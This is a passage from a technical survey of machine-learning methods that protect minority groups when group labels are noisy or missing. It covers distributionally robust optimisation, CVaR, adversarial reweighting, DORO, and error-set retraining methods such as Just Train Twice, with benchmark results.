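The inferred labels were almost perfect for the squares, and the results barely changed. On the cancer images, about a third of the labels for healthy tissue were wrong, and accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower after Group DRO than after the first round. On the smiling task, only 6 of the 30 images in one inferred minority group belonged there, and the choice between models was unreliable. The large gain on that task is therefore unlikely to be a benefit of the wrong labels.

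Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, derive a limit on the damage. They studied fairness rules such as equal rates of positive answers, but the same inequality holds for a group's accuracy:

$$\bigl|\,\text{accuracy on the true group}-\text{accuracy on the recorded group}\,\bigr|\;\le\;\gamma .$$

Here γ is the total variation distance between the two groups, which measures how much their distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the recorded group is the same size as the true one, γ is at most the share of true members whose label is wrong. Suppose a group has 100 members, and the records leave out 20 of them and include 20 outsiders. A network that classifies 90 of the recorded 100 correctly may be right about all the outsiders and wrong about all the missing members, which would make its accuracy on the true group 70%.

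The condition on size matters a great deal for minority groups. Suppose 5% of the background labels for waterbirds are wrong. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water are then recorded as waterbirds on land, a group that keeps 53 of its 56 true members. About half of the recorded minority group is therefore majority images, and the limit on the gap in accuracy rises from 5 points to about 50. The loss that group DRO computes for this group would also be misleadingly low, because the network already does well on the majority images.

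Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first enforces the fairness rule on every distribution within distance γ of the recorded group, which protects the true group if γ is large enough but can be overcautious. The second uses a small extra dataset with both true and recorded group labels to estimate how often each kind of mistake occurs, then enforces the rule for the worst case among all assignments of people to true groups that fit those estimates. In two case studies, models trained with either remedy satisfied the rule for the true groups on average, while models trained on the recorded labels alone did not.

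## Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Group DRO and last-layer retraining on group-balanced data both depend on group labels, which are often missing, partly for legal reasons. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point to the EU's data protection regulation, which restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. US lenders must treat applicants fairly but, with some exceptions, may not ask about race, religion or sex, as Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*. Many people also prefer not to disclose such information, and labelling hundreds of thousands of photographs or comments by hand is expensive.

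Even a developer who can afford to collect group labels, and is allowed to, may not know which groups to label. The makers of a speech recogniser, for example, can't list every accent it handles badly. The number of possible groups also grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 groups, most of them tiny.

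*Fairness without demographics* is the attempt to protect such groups without knowing who belongs to them.

### Guarding against every nearby mixture

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume that the data come from several hidden groups of unknown size. Their method trains for the worst result over all reweightings of the data that are close enough to the original. If P is the original distribution and Q a reweighted one, the distance between them is the chi-squared divergence,

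$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{Q}{P}-1\right)^2\right],$$

where Q/P is the factor by which an example's weight changes. All the distributions within distance r of P form a *chi-squared ball*, and training minimises the highest average loss in that ball, R_dro(θ; r).

This protects a hidden group because the group is itself a reweighting of the data. If it makes up a share a, its members get 1/a times their usual weight and everyone else gets none. For a minority, no factor then differs from 1 by more than 1/a − 1, so the group lies inside the ball of radius (1/a − 1)². Its average loss can't exceed the worst in the ball:

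$$R_{\text{group}}(\theta)\;\le\;R_{\text{dro}}\!\left(\theta;\,(1/a-1)^2\right).$$

If a group makes up 20% of the data, its members' weight rises fivefold and the radius is 4² = 16. For a 5% group, the weight rises twentyfold and the radius is 19² = 361. The larger ball contains many more distributions, most of which resemble no real group, so the guarantee is looser for smaller groups.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of all examples wrong. The worst distribution in the ball moves weight from correct examples to wrong ones, which raises the error rate to 0.01 + √(r × 0.01 × 0.99), up to a maximum of 100%.

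| Group's share | Radius | Guaranteed limit on the group's error | Highest error the group could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 41% | 5% |
| 5% | 361 | 100% | 20% |

The last column assumes that every error falls in the group. The guarantee puts no limit on the 5% group's error rate, even though the classifier is 99% accurate. The guarantee is looser than it needs to be, because the proof treats every example as if its weight changed as much as a group member's. The group's true distance from P is at most 1/a − 1, which is 4 for the 20% group and 19 for the 5% group. Using these values as the radii would lower the limits to 21% and 44%.

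Hashimoto and colleagues expect the bound to be tight when losses differ greatly between groups but little within them. It is loosest when a group with a low average loss contains a few members with very high losses. Training then concentrates on those few members and does little for the group that does badly.

In practice the method needs no search over distributions. It minimises

$$C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\right]}+\eta,$$

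where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds a threshold η, or zero if it doesn't, and C grows with the radius. Examples below the threshold have no influence, and the influence of the others is proportional to their excess. With η = 0.95, a waterbird on land with a loss of 3.0 pulls on the weights, while a landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 doesn't.

### How a fair start becomes unfair

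Hashimoto and colleagues model what happens when people leave a system that serves them badly and each new model learns only from the current users. If group k has λ_k users in one round, the expected number in the next is

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(R_k)+b_k,$$

where R_k is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers. Suppose each of two groups gains 1,000 newcomers per round and loses users in proportion to its error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a 50% error rate at 2,000. Two groups that join in equal numbers thus end up supplying 83% and 17% of the training data. The next model then has even less reason to serve the smaller one.

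Having equal group sizes and equal losses does not protect either group if a small change in the mix can make the model favour the other. For example, suppose a model must guess a single number for everyone, half of the users want −1 and half want +1, and the loss is the distance from the guess. Zero is a fair answer, since it gives everyone a loss of 1. But if one group gains a single user, the guess with the lowest average loss becomes exactly what that group wants, and the other group's loss doubles.

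A less artificial simulation has two clusters of points, each with two classes. One straight boundary classifies both clusters accurately, but each cluster also has its own best boundary, which is no better than chance on the other. Both clusters start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 per round. At first, ERM finds the shared boundary. Then random fluctuations leave slightly fewer users in the right-hand cluster, so ERM tilts the boundary to suit the left-hand one, and more right-hand users leave. After 500 rounds, the right-hand cluster still gains newcomers, but its share of the data is close to zero.

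In most of the repeated runs with ERM, the losing cluster's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the chi-squared method, set to protect groups that make up at least 20% of the data, that accuracy stayed at about 80%. Even when the minority made up 1% of the data, its accuracy was 75%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share stays above a chosen minimum if its loss stays low enough in every round. Suppose no group keeps more than 90% of its users per round, newcomers are split evenly between two groups, and the minimum is 20%. With the retention rule above, a group stays above the minimum if its error rate is at most 25% in every round. But to guarantee this from the chi-squared bound, without group labels, the classifier would have to get fewer than 0.4% of all examples wrong. The method therefore does much better in the simulation than the bound can guarantee.

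Retraining can also change how people present themselves. In *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022) simulated people who adjust their features to get a better decision, with 20% of them in a minority. Where people adjusted least, repeated ERM settled at 89.3% accuracy for the majority and 54.0% for the minority. A distributionally robust objective settled at 68.7% and 67.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 83.4% to 68.4%. No linear classifier could fit both groups in this simulation, so protecting one had to lower accuracy for the other. A network that can learn a core feature shared by all groups may face a smaller trade-off.

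### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the account on people, using software that suggests the next word. They trained simple language models that predict each word from the one before, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each model learned from 366,361 tweets, of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were in African-American English. They used both ERM and the chi-squared method on each of the five mixes, which made ten systems.

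The study recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, with 50 for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten new tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers used the answers to estimate satisfaction and retention for any mix of dialects, then simulated how the two groups would grow and shrink.

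For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with the chi-squared method and 3.7 with ERM, and estimated retention was 85% instead of 70%. Both measures fell slightly for the other dialect. This supports the idea that training on hard examples can keep a minority using a product, but workers were assigned a dialect at random and none of them actually left a service. Their comments also suggest that they especially valued completed slang, so some of the gain may reflect what people like in autocomplete rather than a general advantage of the method.

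### Training on the highest losses

A simpler objective is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. With α = 0.2, CVaR ignores the 80% of examples with the lowest losses, whereas ERM counts every example. A group that makes up at least a fraction α of the examples can't have an average loss higher than the CVaR. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit is tighter than the one from the chi-squared ball. For the classifier with a 1% error rate, CVaR gives limits of 5% and 20%, as shown in the last column of the table above.

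Under the tighter limit, a batch of 128 examples leaves about six to learn from if α is 5%. Li and colleagues found that such small selections can produce a poor model, so they instead weight each example by how well its gradient matches the average gradient of the high-loss set. An example can then influence training even if its own loss is moderate.

Someone also has to choose α. To do this, Li and colleagues suggest estimating a group's size with coin flips that protect privacy. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. If a share β says "yes", the estimated size of the group is 2β − ½, so 35% "yes" answers imply a group of 20%. No single answer reveals much about the person who gave it. With 1,000 people, however, the standard error is about three points, which is large relative to a 5% group.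 The method also requires knowing in advance which group to ask about.

### An adversary that needs a pattern

Lahoti and colleagues call their alternative *adversarially reweighted learning*. A second model, the adversary, sees each example's features and class label and assigns it a weight. The two models train in turn, the adversary to raise the weighted loss and the classifier to lower it:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)=1+\frac{n\,f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)} .$$

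The adversary's raw output f lies between 0 and 1, and the added 1 keeps every example's weight above zero. The adversary has to predict where the errors are from the features and label, so unlike CVaR it can't simply select the examples with the highest losses. If the classifier fails on most positive examples from one postcode, the adversary can learn to raise their weight, but a simple adversary can't learn to identify wrong labels that are scattered at random.

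The adversary also can't identify a group that can't be predicted from the features and labels. A simple adversary can miss even a predictable group. In Waterbirds, for example, the minorities are the images whose background doesn't match the label. An adversary that adds a score for the background to a score for the label can't rank both minorities above both majorities. A more flexible adversary could, but it could also memorise individual outliers. Lahoti and colleagues got the best results on their small datasets with a linear adversary.

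They tested the method on income data (Adult), law school admissions (LSAC) and predictions of reoffending (COMPAS), with race and sex removed from the inputs. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, for everyone and for the worst-off group. The chi-squared results use the better of two ways of choosing that method's settings.

| Dataset | ERM, all / worst group | Chi-squared, all / worst group | Adversary, all / worst group |
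|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 / 0.867 | 0.899 / 0.869 | 0.907 / 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.813 / 0.790 | 0.709 / 0.683 | 0.823 / 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 / 0.674 | 0.699 / 0.616 | 0.743 / 0.658 |

The adversary helped on Adult and LSAC but slightly harmed the worst group on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues link this to how predictable the groups are. A linear model could infer race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how often guessing the most common race would be right. The order was different for sex, which the model could infer with 78% accuracy on COMPAS and 58% on LSAC.

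Some of the gain on Adult may come from something close to class balancing, which doesn't need an adversary. The adversary gave high weights to all the people with high incomes, who make up 23% of the data, including those the classifier already got right.

### When noise looks like a minority

A wrong label produces a high loss, just as an unusual example does. Under the background-only rule on Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a loss of 3.0, and so does a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird". If 2% of the labels were wrong, there would be about 70 such landbirds, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land. A method that weights images by loss alone would treat both kinds the same, and the mislabelled images would train the network to classify landbirds as waterbirds.

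Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2018 and left open whether an algorithm could be both fair to hidden groups and robust to outliers. When Lahoti and colleagues flipped labels at random in the Adult dataset, the chi-squared method, set to protect groups of 20%, performed about as well as the adversarial method until more than a fifth of the labels were wrong. Beyond that level, mislabelled examples alone can make up a group of the protected size. The chi-squared method's accuracy then fell sharply, and the adversarial method also lost accuracy.

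In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) first tried to show that outliers make CVaR and the chi-squared method inaccurate and unstable. On COMPAS, both methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. After that, both methods were accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again but barely affected ERM.

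The second half of this experiment is convincing because the flipped labels are certainly wrong. The first half is less convincing because removing a fifth of the data based on loss could also remove hard but genuine cases. The groups measured were also broad (white people, others, men and women), so the results provide little evidence about small minorities.

*Distributional and outlier robust optimisation* (DORO) discards the small fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each batch, then applies CVaR or the chi-squared objective to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy, measured over 16 overlapping groups for CelebA and CivilComments.

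| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared | Chi-squared with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

DORO improved every score, although some of the gains are smaller than the uncertainty. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points under CVaR to 4.0 with DORO.

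DORO cannot necessarily tell noise from minority examples. With the best CVaR settings on CelebA, it discards two examples from each batch of 400. Such a batch contains on average 3.4 blond men, the group that an ERM network misclassifies most often, and the rule would discard them as readily as it discards wrongly labelled examples. The gain in worst-group accuracy suggests that the discarded examples did more harm than good overall, but it doesn't show whether they were noise or minority examples.

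Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can always distinguish a minority group from noise using the data alone. Suppose model A has a loss of 4 on 5% of the examples and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 1 on all of them. If the 5% are real people, the worst tenth of the population has an average loss of 2 under A and 1 under B, so B is better. If the 5% are noise, A is better because it has no loss on any real person. The training data are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an assumption about what noise looks like, or evidence from outside the losses, such as how soon the network forgets an example in a second round of training.

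### Attempts since 2025

Recent work mostly adds such assumptions. Luo and colleagues assume that members of a group resemble each other and noisy examples don't. For each example, they compute the gradient of the last layer, which combines the feature vector with the size of the error, and link the example to those with the most similar gradients. An adversary proposes weights, which then spread along the links. A lone mislabelled image loses most of its weight to its neighbours, while members of a hidden group keep each other's weights high. The assumption can fail, because labelling errors sometimes come in clusters, such as the Waterbirds landbirds with misleading species names, and a minority with two or three members may look like noise.

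In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) object that DORO's algorithm isn't guaranteed to find a good solution, and that CVaR is the opposite of robust estimation because it gives weight only to the largest losses. Their algorithm tolerates arbitrary corruption in a share ε of the training examples, with an error that grows in proportion to √ε. The proof covers models such as logistic regression, but not deep networks.

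The method also protects against a different kind of change, small shifts in the inputs, measured by how far examples have to move. For these models, this amounts to minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on large model weights, and no hidden group gets extra weight. Li and colleagues thus avoid the conflict between noise and minorities by choosing a kind of robustness in which it doesn't arise.

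Better confidence estimates may help in the narrower case of rare classes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating a model, so that its confidence matches how often it is right, helps detectors distinguish mislabelled examples from examples of rare classes. However, rare classes are an easier case than hidden groups, because the labels already show which examples might belong to them.

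*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) sorts people into learned groups and trains a separate classifier for each, instead of weighting by loss. The aim is that no group would do better with another group's classifier. This could help where groups need different rules, as in the two-cluster example, but the learned groups may not match any that matter legally or to the public.

Flags that identify minority groups imperfectly can still be useful. In 2026, Kumar flagged the Waterbirds images for which blurring changed the network's answer. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%) belonged to a minority group, but rebalancing with these flags instead of group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true labels. Blurring should also change the answer on a memorised image with a wrong label, so on noisier data the flags could also include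 mislabelled images.

### Choosing a model without group labels

The results for DORO depend on group labels. Zhai and colleagues trained without them but used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. On CelebA, they also tried deciding when to stop by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy |
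|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2% | 45.4% |
| Chi-squared | 63.4% | 20.7% |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 65.4% | 22.1% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies with α fixed at 0.2, so some differ from the tuned scores above. Plain ERM did best when models were selected without group labels, even with selection by lowest CVaR on the validation set.

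Zhai and colleagues cite a theorem that explains why this is so hard. Without assumptions about the groups, no selection rule is provably better than picking the model with the highest average accuracy, because for any rule there are possible groups on which its choice does no better. The theorem doesn't rule out gains in particular cases. Lahoti and colleagues chose their settings by overall AUC, and their adversary still helped on two datasets. But a developer with no group labels can't check whether they have achieved such a gain. Even a small validation set from volunteers who state their group would make that check possible for the groups it covers.

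## Using the first model's mistakes to find minority examples

A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes where the shortcut fails. The background-only rule on Waterbirds misclassifies 240 of the 4,795 training images, and those 240 are exactly the two minority groups. Someone without group labels could therefore collect a first model's errors and emphasise them in a second round of training. CVaR and the chi-squared method also emphasise examples with high losses, but they reselect them at every step. Most of the methods below select examples once, using the first model, and keep that selection fixed.

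A real network's mistakes are an imperfect guide to which examples are in the minority. A network that has memorised the minority examples no longer gets them wrong, and networks also misclassify blurred images, images from small classes and mislabelled images.

### Fine-tuning on forgettable examples

Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked at errors throughout training instead of only at the end. They called an example *forgettable* if the model classified it correctly and later misclassified it, or if the model never learned it. To find these examples in MultiNLI, they trained a weak model that ignores word order and has only 560,000 weights. For this model, 63,390 of the 392,703 training pairs were forgettable.

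The forgettable pairs included many exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in the full training set was 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the others. Among the forgettable pairs, it was 0.26 for entailment pairs and 0.30 for the others.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all the pairs for three epochs. They then trained the resulting model for three more epochs on only the forgettable pairs, at one fifth of the learning rate. The table compares this with other choices for the second round. HANS is the test set designed so that the overlap shortcut fails.

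| Pairs in the second round | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 63,390 random pairs | 84.3% | 63.6% |
| 17,748 pairs forgettable for BERT itself | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| 46,740 pairs forgettable for a small recurrent network | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| 63,390 pairs forgettable for the weak model | 83.1% | 70.5% |

The random pairs show that extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. The weak model's forgettable pairs also worked better than BERT's own, even when the researchers cut them to the same number. This is probably because a weak model memorises less, so it still gets more of the exceptions wrong.

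For a model trained on Quora question pairs, the same method raised accuracy on PAWS, a test set of questions with scrambled word order, from 34.5% to 48.8%. That is a large gain, but it only brings accuracy to about the level of random guessing. A larger language model, XLNet, improved from 48.4% to 65.2%.

Part of the gain on HANS may come from a general shift in BERT's answers. Before the second round, BERT could already separate entailment from non-entailment on HANS, but only with a cut-off far above the usual 50%. Afterwards, the best cut-off was 50%. The accuracies on ordinary MultiNLI test pairs show a similar shift.

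| Test pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, high overlap | 89.9% | 85.1% |
| Entailment, low overlap | 76.0% | 73.4% |
| Not entailment, high overlap | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| Not entailment, low overlap | 84.6% | 85.0% |

BERT became less likely to answer "entailment" at both levels of overlap. Accuracy on entailment pairs with low overlap, which are exceptions to the shortcut, fell from an already low level, and this lowered worst-group accuracy over these four groups. But the changes were larger at high overlap, which suggests that BERT also relied somewhat less on the shortcut.

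Fine-tuning on the forgettable pairs worked poorly without the first round. BERT fine-tuned only on its own 17,748 forgettable pairs scored 49.6% on MultiNLI and 37.9% on HANS, compared with 74.7% and 50.8% when fine-tuned on the same number of random pairs.

The weak model also has to rely on the shortcut that the second round is meant to remove. The method did not improve results on three other test sets for MultiNLI. One of them contains pairs that are hard to classify from the second sentence alone, and accuracy on it rose from 76.5% to 78.0% when Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a weak model that saw only the second sentence.

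### Just Train Twice

The method in *Just Train Twice* keeps all the training data in the second round and gives the errors extra weight:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the *error set*, E.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with each error counted λ times:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

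The second model is trained from the original pretrained network and uses only the first model's list of errors. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, and T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across the four standard benchmarks, the method closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO.

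Keeping the error set fixed seems to help. When the researchers updated it every 50 epochs using the second model's errors, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6%. When they updated it every 10 epochs, accuracy fell to 77.1%, close to the 75.9% they obtained with CVaR, possibly because minority images leave the set and lose their extra weight once the second model fits them.

### What the error set contains

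*Just Train Twice* used group labels to check which examples the first model had found. In the table, the worst group is the one on which ERM has the lowest test accuracy.

| Benchmark | Worst group's share of training data | Its share of the error set | Share of the worst group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
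| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

The first model's errors include most of the worst group's examples, but most of the errors come from other groups. For Waterbirds, the reported proportions imply an error set of about 257 images. The last column shows the effect of counting each of these images 100 times.

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the reweighted data |
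|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 13% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | about 68 | 23% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 16% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 48% |

More than half of the errors are waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds are the smaller class. But the reweighting removes most of the correlation between background and label. After reweighting, the background is water for about 75% of waterbirds and 64% of landbirds, compared with 95% and 5% before.

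The misclassified waterbirds on water are also useful. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every error with a random image from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups, and which images it selects from each group matters little.

On CivilComments, the method comes close to plain class balancing. The error set is about 11% of the training data, the same as the share of toxic comments, and toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in it as in the full data, whichever identity they mention. The first model must therefore have predicted "non-toxic" for almost every comment. Counting each error six times, as the method does here, raises toxic comments to a little over 40% of the data. *Just Train Twice* notes that simple label balancing does about as well as group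 DRO on this benchmark.

Non-toxic comments that mention an identity hardly appear in the error set. ERM classified only 74.6% of the non-toxic comments in the "black" identity group correctly, but the method gives almost none of them extra weight, so it would do little directly to help people whose non-toxic posts are removed by a moderation system.

On MultiNLI, the worst group is only about twice as common among the errors as in the full data, so most of the errors are pairs that are hard for other reasons. The gain in worst-group accuracy was also the smallest of the four, at 4.7 points.

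### When the first model memorises everything

If the first model fits every training example, the error set is empty and the second round is ordinary ERM. Sagawa and colleagues' standard ERM network on Waterbirds would provide no errors to use, because it classified all its training images correctly. *Just Train Twice* avoids this problem with strong weight decay and a short first round. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first round lasted 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it was much shorter or longer.

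Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, tried to prevent the network from memorising the exceptions. They gave each training example its own adjustable numbers bᵢ, one per class, and added them to the network's output during the first round:

$$\min_{\theta,\,b}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\bigr).$$

For a waterbird on land, training can lower the loss by adjusting bᵢ, so it pushes the network less towards memorising the image. After the first round, the researchers removed the bᵢ values and collected the examples the network misclassified. They then continued training all layers of the same network, with extra weight on those examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the second round.

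| Epochs in the first round | Without the extra numbers | With them (λ = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| 100 | 75.2% | 88.8% |
| 120 | 68.9% | 88.5% |

Without the extra numbers, a long first round removed the benefit of the second. With them, its length hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues also compared continuing to train the first model with starting a new one, using the same error set for both. Continuing gave higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for every length of the first round they tried. They think what the network learns in the biased first round helps it in the second. The comparison covers only one dataset, but it suggests that starting from a strongly biased model need not hurt worst-group accuracy if the second round is well balanced and can change every layer.

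### Automatic feature reweighting

A network that has memorised its training set still makes informative mistakes on new examples. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, therefore split the training set at random. They train a network with ERM on 80% of it until convergence, then run it on the other 20%. If pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label of held-out example i, the example's weight is

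$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma p_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\,e^{-\gamma p_j}},$$

where β_y is 1 divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. The setting γ determines how strongly the weights favour examples that the network predicts badly. With γ = 0, the method only balances the classes.

The second round trains only the last layer. It starts from that layer's first-round weights φ̂ and minimises

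$$\sum_i \mu_i\,\ell(\phi;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\phi-\hat\phi\|^2 .$$

The penalty keeps the layer close to its starting point so that it doesn't fit the heavily weighted examples at the expense of the others.

Two images from Waterbirds show how the weights work. Suppose the network relies only on the background and assigns the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a landbird on land and 0.05 for a waterbird on land. A fifth of the training set contains about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds. With γ = 4, the weights before division by their sum are

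$$\text{landbird on land: }\frac{e^{-4\times0.95}}{736}=0.00003,\qquad \text{waterbird on land: }\frac{e^{-4\times0.05}}{223}=0.0037 .$$

The waterbird gets about 121 times the weight of the landbird. Class balancing accounts for a factor of 3.3 and the difference in probability for a factor of 36.6. Within each class, this network would give every minority image 36.6 times the weight of a majority image. Majority images are 19 times as common, so the minority would get about two thirds of the total weight. A γ of about 3.3 would give the two groups equal weight.

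Qiu and colleagues' network also used the birds, so its example weights were different. With γ = 4.4, landbirds on land received 23% of the total weight, landbirds on water 15%, and each group of waterbirds 31%. This is close to group balance, although nobody used group labels to compute the weights. But the weighted fifth of the training set contains only about 11 images of waterbirds on land, and they received nearly a third of the total weight.

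The table compares the methods by worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | ERM | Just Train Twice | Automatic feature reweighting | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round starts from | no second round | pretrained network | first model, last layer only | first model, all layers |
| Waterbirds | 72.6% (97.3%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 90.4% (94.2%) | 89.2% (91.4%) |
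| CelebA | 47.2% (95.6%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 82.0% (91.3%) | 83.5% (88.0%) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% (82.4%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 73.4% (81.4%) | 71.2% (79.6%) |
| CivilComments | 57.4% (92.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.7% (89.8%) | 79.3% (88.3%) |

The last figure for CivilComments is hard to compare with the others because Li and colleagues got 77.7% when they ran Just Train Twice themselves.

Automatic feature reweighting also added an average of only 6% to the training time of ERM, while Just Train Twice added 205%. On chest X-rays from two sources, automatic feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 4.4% to 56.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

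CelebA shows a limit of any method that weights examples by the first model's predictions. The network does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, who are about 16 times as numerous. If γ is large enough to give blond men sufficient weight, blond women get too much, and accuracy on other groups falls. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the most balanced weights possible from those predictions and the class labels, and it couldn't balance the groups either. With true group labels, retraining the same last layer reached 86%.

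### How much depends on labelled validation data

These methods train without group labels, but their best results depend on a validation set that has them. Choosing the settings for *Just Train Twice* by average validation accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. An ERM model chosen with group labels scored higher than these reduced accuracies on both datasets. Idrissi and colleagues' results on model choice also suggest that group labels matter for validation.

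The validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the usual set, or 119 images, was enough to reach 86.9%. With half as many, the score fell to 76.0%, probably because only six or seven of those images were waterbirds on land. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set still contained 993 images, and the score didn't fall.

Qiu and colleagues report that five labelled validation images were nearly enough to tune their method on Waterbirds. Last-layer retraining on the same five images did worse than ERM. Five images are too few to measure accuracy well on four groups, so probably almost any setting worked. The method did well across the whole range of γ they searched, from 4 to 20.

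The right range for γ differs between datasets, however. In a test with no tuning, γ = 2 gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while γ = 8 gave 84.1% on Waterbirds and 61.0% on CelebA. Someone without group labels could expect either value to improve on ERM but would not know which to choose.

Li and colleagues propose choosing the model whose accuracy differs least between classes, a rule that needs only class labels. With this rule, their method scored 89.1% on Waterbirds, 80.1% on CelebA, 70.8% on MultiNLI and 79.3% on CivilComments, at most 3.4 points below its scores with group labels. With the same rule, Just Train Twice scored 87.1% on Waterbirds and 75.4% on CelebA, far above its scores when the model was chosen by average accuracy.

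They prove that if all groups have similar accuracy, the classes must too, but the reverse doesn't hold. On the standard Waterbirds validation set, a classifier that uses only the background gets half of each class right, so its class accuracies are equal even though its worst-group accuracy is zero. Comparing class accuracies probably works on the benchmarks because their worst groups tend to belong to one class and lower its accuracy. It could fail badly where a shortcut harms both classes equally.

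### More precise ways to find the minority

Since 2024, several methods have tried to select fewer majority examples. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) compares the training set with a second dataset that has a different mix of groups. It trains a classifier to predict the label in the training set, and also rewards it if the relationship between its output and the label changes in the second dataset. The bird's shape predicts the label equally well in both datasets, so this pushes the classifier towards using the background. Its output then serves as a group label.

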